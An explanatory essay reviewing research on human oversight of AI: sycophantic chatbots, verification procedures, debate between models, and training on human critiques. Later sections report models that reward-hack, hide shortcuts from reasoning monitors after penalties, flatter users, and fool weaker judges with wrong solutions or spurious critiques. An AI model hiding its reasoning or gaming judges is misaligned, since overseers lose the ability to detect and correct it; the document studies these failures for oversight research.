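| Whatever it chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses, even though the numbers it showed were valid examples of the rule. Similarly, a model could support the reviewer's objection with true stories of joint projects whose authors had exaggerated their roles, and leave out projects whose authors hadn't. But the puzzle was abstract and took about five minutes, so people may react differently when they know the subject or care about the answer.

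Experiments with more realistic conversations give mixed results. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 people in total. One used hypothetical conflicts, and in the other people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. In both, people given an agreeable model were more certain they had been right and less willing to make amends than people given a less agreeable one. Some of that gap may exist because the less agreeable model's disagreement made people less certain.

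Naveed and Fain found less of an effect when 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with their versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People became slightly more confident on average, and the increase didn't differ significantly between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the version told to prioritize accuracy, 9.7% with the most agreeable version, and 3.6% with the model without special instructions, so more agreement didn't always mean fewer doubts. The model without special instructions was already quite agreeable, which may have left little room for a difference.

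Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. If the fellowship chose its model by asking reviewers which one they liked, it might pick one that was worse at testing their reasons. The reviewers might not notice that it was worse. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students fix machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one of which went along with their misconceptions. Students corrected fewer misconceptions and did worse with that chatbot, but 71% noticed no difference between the two.

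### Checking the claim instead of trusting the reply

In all these exchanges, the person has to decide how far to believe the model. Zhang and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids this. It borrows from interactive proofs, a method in computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. The model acts as the prover and the person as the verifier, who accepts a claim based only on checks she carries out herself.

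In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap. She then draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one, each draw has a 1% chance of selecting it, whatever the model writes. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed. If she runs out of time first, she also rejects it, but only because she couldn't verify it.

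The number of checks she needs depends on her own mistakes. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest chance that she does a check correctly. Zhang and colleagues assume the worst about her mistakes, namely that a false claim always passes a check she gets wrong. Its chance of passing each check is then at most

1 − c(1 − q)

If a person does 90% of checks correctly and a correct check catches a false claim half the time, a false claim has up to a 55% chance of passing each check. Requiring six passes in a row brings the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%. But a true claim may fail whenever she makes a mistake, so she is guaranteed only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of accepting one, even if the model always supplies what she asks for. If she does 99% of checks correctly, five passes are enough, and she has at least a 95% chance of accepting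 a true claim. For the schedule with 100 requirements, a person who does 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 passes to bring the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%.

Splitting a review into small checks can still help. If a reviewer makes one exact check of the whole claim but has a 6% chance of getting it wrong, the procedure can't guarantee that the risk of accepting a false claim is below 6%. Several easier checks can bring the risk below that, because a false claim has to pass all of them. But each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail and leaves the reviewer less time for the others.

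The guarantees require c to hold in every round, whatever has happened before, though her mistakes need not be independent. That includes rounds when she is tired or when the model presents accurate records in a confusing way. The average success rate in a group of test participants wouldn't establish this. If the fellowship assumed c was 99% but it was actually 80%, the risk of accepting a false claim after five passes could be 7.8% instead of the promised 5%. Nobody has yet measured these figures for people using the procedure. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, one model tried to convince another of wrong answers and succeeded in 6% to 9% of cases. But the second model chose its own questions instead of making prescribed checks, so these results don't test the guarantees.

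The procedure can use the reviewer's suspicions without depending on why she has them. She may choose some checks because an applicant annoys her, as long as she also makes random checks with a probability fixed in advance. Only the random checks need to count towards the guarantee. This would help with the factual statements in a recommendation, such as who wrote the software, because she can compare them with records. It can't certify that an applicant will do good independent research, since no record can establish that.

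## What debate does to a judge who already has a view

When no record can settle a question, the fellowship could have a second model argue against the first and let the reviewer decide between them. But she may already lean one way because she has read the file or has firm opinions about joint projects, and the debaters have to persuade her from that starting point.

Bayes' rule shows why her starting point matters. In terms of odds, it is

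odds after the debate = odds before the debate × strength of the debate

The strength of a debate is how many times more likely such a debate would be if the applicant deserved a place than if he didn't. Suppose he does deserve one and the strength is 3. A reviewer who started out 50% confident that he deserved a place ends at 75% and accepts him. A reviewer who started at 20% ends at 43% and rejects him, because her odds rise from 1 to 4 to only 3 to 4. Both reviewers responded to the debate in the same way, by multiplying their odds by 3, but the second would have changed her decision only if the strength had been above 4.

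A judge who keeps a wrong verdict may therefore have reasoned well from a bad starting point. She may also have examined the arguments against her view more critically, as people did with arguments about the death penalty, and so found the same debate less convincing than a neutral judge would. Debate also supplies ready-made reasons for either verdict. If a cover letter has put the reviewer off, she may find an objection about authorship in the debate that she can use to justify her verdict.

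Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, but in early experiments, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text they couldn't fully access. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that was hidden from the judges, and the judges reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters in a similar arrangement. Human judges were right up to 88% of the time, and making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy. But judges had little reason to hold an opinion about a text they hadn't read. Later researchers studied judges who did have an opinion, or who knew which answer the model favoured.

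### Debates about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues wrote questions about ten scientific and technological subjects, including nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements that fitted the general ones. In the supersonic example, one said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other said that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. About half the participants began with the false general belief.

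In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one specific statement for three rounds, using at most 100 words per round, and had to argue consistently from the matching general statement. In consultancy, one copy defended either the true or the false statement, and the participant could question it. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one case. Three of the experiments tested people judging alone.

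| | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53.1 | 57.1 |

Only the 16-point gain after debate was statistically significant. Consultancy raised confidence the most, although it made nobody more accurate on average.

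The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which makes its gain look more impressive than it is. People who guessed again at random would also have moved from 41% towards 50%. After debate, 53 of 92 people were right, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

It is fairer to compare how often people changed their minds in each direction. Of the 38 people who were right before the debate, only four switched to the wrong answer, while 19 of the 54 who were wrong switched to the right one. At those rates, a group that began where the consultancy group did would have finished at

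(0.5125 × 34/38) + (0.4875 × 19/54) ≈ 63%

So the low start doesn't explain the benefit away, but the estimate depends on just 23 people who changed their minds.

People with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and those with the true one improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own, and the first group had much more room to improve. That group still did worse than chance after the debate, as one would expect if they took the arguments into account but started from a mistaken view.

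The false side was also unusually hard to defend. In a sample debate, one model's argument includes the fact that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, which leaves its opponent with the claim that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Few disagreements about a job applicant depend on such a well-documented fact. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

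### Whether the effect carries over

If a debate gives a judge a new reason, that reason should influence her other judgments too. The third experiment in the table tests something close to this. Participants read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the 1970s ban might have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight.

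They were right 58.4% of the time, but the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%, so they may have been guessing. Carro and colleagues note that people did about as well on the related question as on the one debated, and suggest that the benefit carries over. This is weak evidence, because the true difference could be more than ten points in either direction. The debaters also had to argue from the general statement, so a participant only needed to learn that supersonic airliners had existed to answer both questions. Learning a fact this way is a simple kind of formation, and the experiment doesn't show whether judges would also adopt a standard, such as how much credit to give for joint work.

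### Combining several judges

The largest gains came from combining verdicts. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three, matching judges who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Weighting by confidence made two more groups correct both before and after the debate, so it didn't increase the gain. Most of the extra gain from voting is a matter of arithmetic. If three judges are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

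p² × (3 − 2p)

If three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p rises from 0.45 to 0.58, the majority's accuracy rises from 43% to 62%. The individual judges in the groups improved by 13 points, and voting increased that gain to 19. By the same formula, voting lowers accuracy when judges are right less than half of the time, so it would magnify a mistaken view that most of them share.

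Judges became more confident but no more accurate after talking to each other. In another of the experiments, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. Confidence predicted accuracy better straight after a debate, when judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

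### Judges with firm views about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. They assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, for example that surgical masks block the virus better than homemade ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for one side or both, citing sources, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

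Judges with mainstream views improved from 64.2% to 71.1% after debate but fell from 63.4% to 56.0% after consultancy. Sceptics improved either way, from 62.0% to 69.0% after debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% after consultancy. The difference between the sceptics' final scores could be due to chance.

The direction of the changes follows a pattern that also appears in the study by Carro and colleagues. The table gives each kind of change as a share of all verdicts. Some of the figures for Rahman and colleagues are calculated from the published accuracy and the share of answers that changed.

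| | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Carro, debate | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Carro, consultancy | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Rahman, mainstream judges, debate | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Rahman, mainstream judges, consultancy | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Rahman, sceptical judges, debate | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Rahman, sceptical judges, consultancy | 14.9% | 19.9% |

Judges corrected their mistakes about as often after a debate as after hearing a single advocate, but fewer of them abandoned correct answers after a debate. In consultancy, the single-advocate format, the advocate defends the wrong answer half of the time, with no opponent to contradict it. When mainstream judges started out right and heard a consultant argue for the wrong answer, only 39.5% kept the right one, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. The sceptics may have trusted the AI less, but the study doesn't show why they held out better.

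For the fellowship, this suggests that a second model would mainly protect reviewers' correct doubts from a persuasive first model. How much protection they need depends on how often the first model is wrong. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were right 83.9% of the time when the consultant defended the truth and 37.4% when it didn't. With a for the share of cases in which the consultant is right, their overall accuracy would be

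(a × 83.9%) + ((1 − a) × 37.4%)

If judges reacted to a more reliable consultant's arguments in the same way, they would match the 70.1% accuracy they achieved after debate when the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and reach about 77% when it was right 85% of the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore comes partly from comparing it with an advisor that is right only half the time.

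The comparison wasn't randomized either. All 68 people judged consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of these judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges had more practice and may have been better at assessing arguments, though their initial answers were only slightly more accurate, at 63.2% compared with 61.4%.

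The study also provides less evidence about prior beliefs than its design suggests, because mainstream judges and sceptics were about equally accurate before they heard any arguments. A person's general view of the pandemic was therefore a poor guide to her first answer on a particular claim. For example, someone who believes in masks may wrongly reject a claim that homemade masks are inferior. Debate seemed to help mainstream judges more, but a direct test of the difference between the groups was inconclusive.

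Debate made people's confidence more realistic. A common measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. It improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy.

Both teams also tried language models as judges, which matters because Irving and colleagues expected a model to stand in for the human in most debates. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief, and debate moved it slightly further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and opinions of their human judges, it was right 78.5% of the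 time, more often than the people it imitated. A model instructed to hold a belief may not resemble a person who has held one for years, so these results are a poor guide to how human judges behave.

### When the judge knows the model's answer

In these debates, nobody told the judges which side the model would have chosen. An overseer usually knows this, and she also knows that the model is right more often than not. Recchia and colleagues recreated the overseer's situation.

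Their first study had 192 participants, who each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They stated how probable they thought each answer was, talked to GPT-3.5 and then revised their estimates. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Everyone knew the model was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

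Participants' scores rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by adopting the model's direct answers. Those who read both arguments moved less towards these answers. For someone who began at 50%, the average shift would raise confidence in the model's answer to about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

People who had read both arguments were also more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They could benefit on only one question in four.

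Readers who saw the arguments had worse Brier scores, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. The model was right three quarters of the time, so people who trusted it strongly usually scored well. The arguments made readers less confident in the model's answers, but there was no clear sign that they got better at telling which answers to doubt. Considering the opposite can have a similar effect.

### How people caught the model's mistakes

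Each participant faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 still answered it correctly. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 participants' conversations and their notes on how they had reached their conclusions.

| What had happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, combined pieces of information, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer this time | 20 |
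| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of the intended answer | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |
| The participant consulted an outside source | 1 |

In about a fifth of the cases where the model's direct answer was wrong, participants reached the right answer by questioning the model. Their instructions included several ways to do this, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model repeated its answer.

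The researchers didn't analyse the other 120 conversations in the same way. Some of those participants may also have found contradictions but followed the model anyway, and others may have abandoned a correct answer because the model contradicted itself. Without those cases, we can't know how well a contradiction indicates that the model is wrong. Recchia and colleagues also warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently mistaken or skilled at deception. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself readily, and current models are much more capable.

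The participants' methods didn't transfer well to a model either. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 one conversation from each participant and told it to question an assistant in the same way on 72 new questions. They had hoped to raise its accuracy by ten points from 75%, but none of the conversations did. The best result, 84.9%, came from a participant whose conversations were unusually long, and the researchers think the length mainly gave the model more chances to reconsider.

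### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Participants in the first study had only a few minutes per question and couldn't look anything up. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 similar questions over several weeks. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, estimated again, spent about 20 minutes researching online and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written, which they could research to check its answer.

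The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, and people who didn't were right 74% of the time. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers added a $15 bonus for each correct answer and changed the instructions. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would have led a non-expert to something useful.

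More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people became surer of a conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in GPT-4's reasoning. In one case, GPT-4 had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. It explained what several phrases meant before choosing a translation. A reader could confirm most of those meanings, and feel reassured, without checking the one word that distinguished the two translations.

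That may well be what happened, but hard questions could produce the same result without any bias. If GPT-4 was wrong because most of what people write about a subject is misleading, people who researched it honestly would also get the wrong answer. Testing this would require a comparison with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. The study included ten such people, but the paper doesn't give their results separately for the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

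Those ten were right 73% of the time overall, so seeing GPT-4's answers brought no obvious benefit. Their scores also varied far more. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, and two others scored only 50.0% and 58.3%. Among people who had GPT-4's answers but no list, the standard deviation was four points, about two questions out of 48. If each person had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about six points. Differences in difficulty between questions would reduce that, but scores bunched so closely around 75% suggest that many people ended up agreeing with GPT-4.

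The researchers call a related danger the implicit consultancy effect. A judge who can guess what a powerful model would answer may lean towards that answer before hearing any argument. If the fellowship's model has recommended accepting nearly every applicant with famous referees, the reviewer can predict its recommendation from the file. Hiding the recommendation until she has judged for herself would then protect her judgment less than it seems to.

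### Knowing something the model doesn't

These results seem to conflict with earlier, more encouraging ones. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without it. Participants credited strategies such as cross-examining the model.

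Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest that participants may simply have answered the factual questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. If cross-examination had been responsible for their success, longer conversations should have gone better. But participants who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

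That strategy works as long as the person and the model know different things. If someone knows 20% of the answers for certain, and a model is right on 75% of the remaining questions, together they reach

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.75) = 80%

Once the model also knows everything she knows, her contribution disappears, even though she is no worse at judging than before.

The number of messages is only indirect evidence. People presumably ask more about questions they find hard, so longer conversations could have improved their chances and still ended in more wrong answers. The reanalysis also found no such pattern on questions about the content of a long text, where people had also done better than the model. Still, the reanalysis shows that a team can beat its model without the person being good at evaluating the model's arguments. The fellowship's reviewer who once met an applicant at a workshop has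 this kind of advantage, but would lose it if the model learned what happened there.

### The judges' own reasons

None of these three studies tested whether the reasons judges gave were the reasons they decided as they did. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who judged alone picked a statement and rated their confidence but didn't have to explain their choice. Rahman and colleagues asked for a written justification of every final verdict, but their published results concern the verdicts, people's confidence and how the debaters tried to persuade them. Two language models rated the arguments, and both classified the debaters as relying on conflicting evidence for about two thirds of the claims. These ratings describe what the judges read, but a judge may have decided for some other reason.

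Recchia and colleagues came closest because their first study had both the participants' explanations and the conversations, so they could check whether a contradiction a participant cited had really occurred. But citing a real contradiction can still be a rationalization if the participant had already decided to reject the answer. They used the explanations to understand the 72 successes and didn't test whether people would have decided differently without the reasons they gave.

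Their second study produced more suitable material. Participants recorded their screens while they researched, with instructions to adjust their estimate whenever they learned something that made them much more or less sure. Many also wrote a short explanation of their final answer. The recordings could therefore show what someone was reading when her estimate changed, and the researchers could have compared that with the reason she gave afterwards. Instead, they trained GPT-4o on the work of the two best performers to try to make its answers more accurate, but its accuracy didn't improve.

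## What a human critique is worth as a training signal

A judge can pick the right answer and then give a reason that had nothing to do with her choice. The false reason may do no harm if she is deciding a single case, but when a developer trains a model on her work, the harm depends on whether the training method uses only her choice or also her explanation.

### How a judgment reaches the model

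The simplest method uses bare verdicts. Reviewers see two answers to the same question and choose one. The developer then trains a reward model to give every answer a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer reviewers will choose. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, this is

P(A is chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

An answer that scores one point more than its rival should therefore win 73% of the time. The model in training then learns to write the kinds of answers that score high. As with the stiff cover letter, the reward model learns whatever actually influenced the reviewer's choice, and her false reason does no damage because the reward model never receives it.

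Other methods also use what she wrote. They train a generative reward model, or grader for short, which writes a critique of both answers before it chooses one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, reward the grader like this:

| What the grader does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the answer that people rejected | 0 |
| Chooses the right answer, but its critique makes different points from the human one | 1 |
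| Chooses the right answer, and its critique makes mostly the same main points | 1 + λ |

The developer sets λ, a number from 0 to 1, and another model compares the two critiques. A false reason is directly harmful here because the grader gets a higher reward for repeating it.

In debate training, the judge's decision is the reward. One model proposes an answer, another attacks it, and training makes the winner's way of arguing more likely. The method doesn't need the judge's reasons, so a false reason does harm only if it reaches the debaters separately, such as through comments she sends them between rounds. But the real cause of her decision still matters, because if she unknowingly favours friendly answers, the proposer will learn to be friendly.

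### An illustration with 100 rejected answers

In this invented example, reviewers compare pairs of chatbot answers and reject 100, 60 because of a curt tone and 40 because of a factual slip. But in 50 of the 60 tone cases, their critique cites a factual slip. These slips are real, and the reviewers mention tone only for the ten curt answers that had none. Altogether, 90 critiques complain about facts and ten about tone.

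In the tone cases, the answers that reviewers preferred contained slips as often as the ones they rejected, so slips don't explain those choices. The table compares the reviewers' choices with two possible rules. One puts facts first and uses tone to break ties, and the other does the reverse.

| Pairs | Number | Facts first | Tone first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally friendly; only the rejected answer has a slip | 40 | Agrees with reviewers | Agrees |
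| Rejected answer is curter; both have a slip, or neither does | 44 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Rejected answer is curter; only it has a slip | 8 | Agrees | Agrees |
| Rejected answer is curter; only the preferred answer has a slip | 8 | Disagrees | Agrees |

A reward model trained on the verdicts would tend to learn the tone-first rule, which fits all 100 choices. A developer who turned the critiques into a checklist, with the most common complaint at the top, would get the facts-first rule instead. That rule matches the reviewers' choices on 92 of the 100 pairs, so a routine agreement check would hardly reveal that the reviewers decide differently.

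The remaining eight pairs matter despite their small number, because training can make such conflicts more common. A model trained under the tone-first rule, unlike one trained under the facts-first rule, can increase its reward by becoming friendlier but less accurate.

In this case, the false reasons would arguably produce the better model, but only by luck, because most developers prefer accurate answers to friendly ones. If the reviewers had been put off by dangerous advice but had cited spelling mistakes, a checklist based on their critiques would have improved the model's spelling without addressing the dangerous advice. The repair test would expose the problem in either case. If the developer corrected the slips in the 90 answers and asked again, the reviewers would lose their preference in 40 pairs and keep it in 50.

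Rewarding the grader for both the verdict and the critique would teach it to rationalize as the reviewers do. Suppose λ is 1. Over the 60 tone cases, a grader that always picks the friendlier answer and cites tone earns 60 points for its choices and ten for matching critiques. A grader that makes the same choices, but cites a slip in the curter answer whenever it finds one, earns 60 for its choices and 60 for matching critiques, so training would favour it.

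### Whether human reasons improve the grader

Wang and colleagues had a good reason to use critiques: they found that leading models often chose correctly for bad reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. In one example, a person rejected an account of the French Revolution because it had historical errors. The grader also rejected it, but called both accounts factually correct and praised the other one's structure.

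Adding human critiques to the reward helped a little. On seven sets of test comparisons, a seven-billion-parameter grader trained with the critique reward chose correctly 63.4% of the time on average, and one trained the same way without it averaged 61.6%. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The critiques had more effect when the researchers used the two graders to train other models. Four leading models, used as judges, rated the answers of the model trained with the critique-based grader better 52% of the time and those of the other model better 39% of the time. The rest were ties.

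Li and colleagues report larger gains. Their helper model lists the key points a good critique should cover, and it also marks each one as covered, missing or wrong in the grader's critique. The grader earns more for covering points correctly.

| Average accuracy on seven tests | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method, as rerun by Li and colleagues | 66.3% | 67.2% |
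| Li and colleagues' method | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Wang and colleagues' method did hardly better than verdicts alone in this rerun, so how a developer uses critiques seems to matter a great deal. The grader improved when Li and colleagues kept the comparisons fixed and raised the number of human critiques in steps from zero to 12,000. But a much larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, had turned the human critiques into lists of key points and labelled examples for the helper, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge of good answers.

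Neither team's main experiments test whether the critiques gave the reviewers' real reasons. Both teams use the human critique as the standard, so they count a grader's critique as flawed if it doesn't make enough of the same main points. By this measure, the critique reward in Li and colleagues' method reduced the share of Gemma's correct choices that came with flawed critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%. If some reviewers were rationalizing, part of that improvement is Gemma imitating their rationalizations better. Both teams took their human critiques from HelpSteer3, so if its reviewers tended to cite convenient reasons, that would affect both studies.

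The gains in accuracy are better evidence that the critiques contain something useful, because reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers probably wouldn't help a grader predict people's choices on other tests. But a rationalization that points out a real flaw could help the grader as much as the reason that actually led to the person's judgment.

Researchers are applying the same idea to models that act. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes learning a reward from comparisons between sequences of actions, with a reason given for each preference. The reasons can come from a person or a stand-in. A stand-in program that states the exact rule it applied can't rationalize, so success with its reasons wouldn't show that people's reasons work as well. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World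 Models* (2026), a person can give several safety justifications for a single preference. This would suit a reviewer who had two real reasons for her preference, but it would also let her add reasons that hadn't affected it.

### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Even an accurate objection to a model's reasoning text can do harm if a developer trains on it. Google discovered something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task properly.

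According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training, measured by how often it used words connected with them. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

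If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. This was one small run that wasn't part of any production model, but in a comparable run without the reasoning in view, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

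OpenAI had reported the same danger in 2025. In *CoT Monitoring*, researchers rewarded agents partly based on what a monitor found in their reasoning text. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better aligned, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while still taking shortcuts at a significant rate.

Training a model on an overseer's objection can change what the model writes without changing its reasoning. Suppose the fellowship's reviewer objects that the model recommended an applicant because of a famous referee, and she is right. If the developer penalizes reasoning that mentions the referee's fame, the model might stop giving that fame weight, or it might give it the same weight but write about the applicant's research plan instead. In the second case, the reviewer would lose the sentence that let her notice the problem. If her objection was a rationalization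 aimed at a sentence that didn't affect the recommendation, training could remove that sentence without addressing her real complaint or changing the model's real reason.

People write far fewer objections than an automatic system can issue, so training directly on human objections might do little harm. But a grader trained on those objections can apply them to millions of answers. It would be safer for the fellowship to use her objection to investigate the recommendation, for instance by rerunning the model without the referee's name, and then to reward or penalize the recommendation itself.

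### Better labels from critics

A model can write the critique instead of a person. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research which found that critiques by models helped people notice flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and in code (OpenAI's CriticGPT, 2024), although the models sometimes invented problems.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic also helps a weaker model judge answers by a stronger one. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles with answers that a program could check. The study compared debate with open consultancy, in which the stronger model argued for its own answer. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed and why.

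Debate improved the judges' verdicts in three of the five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Most of the improvement came from the judges accepting wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. They rejected right answers about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues think this is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

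In the other two pairs, debate made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer much less often after seeing a critique. It summarized the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of verifying it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and rebuttals made no measurable difference.

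### What happens when debaters train against a judge

Labels that are better at the start of training may not stay better, because the model changes in response to them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on difficult mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve the problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and stayed the same throughout training.

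In the simpler version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether it was right. If six votes were favourable, the solver earned a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the vote and would receive the remaining 0.25 in that case.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy declined, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with direct rewards for correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap, though the gain was only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, since a developer who can't check the answers won't know when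 to stop training.

Slower training may partly explain why debate held up longer. The debate version used a quarter of the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and only half of its training examples were solutions. Slower training would delay any exploitation of the judge, but it wouldn't explain why debate also reached a higher peak.

Debate also let the critic exploit the judge. The judge favoured long critiques, so in early runs critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalizing critiques above a limit of up to 150 words, but short critiques can leave out explanations that would have helped the judge. They expect debate training to produce this kind of judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. They also describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solvers became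 more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections.

A better judge reduces the problem without removing it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics without a critic, mostly against judges larger than themselves. These are the results for the smallest model with three of the judges:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were right, before and after |
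|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Even the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted some fluent wrong solutions. In one, by a slightly larger model, every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

### From model judges to human ones

Human judges also make consistent mistakes that training can exploit. Kenton and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who show that training on human feedback can reward convincing answers that contain factual errors. Elasky and colleagues' finding about verification probably applies to people too. A reviewer who accepts a critic's objection without looking at the file adds no information about whether it is true, so training on that reviewer's judgments doesn't reward the critic for accuracy.

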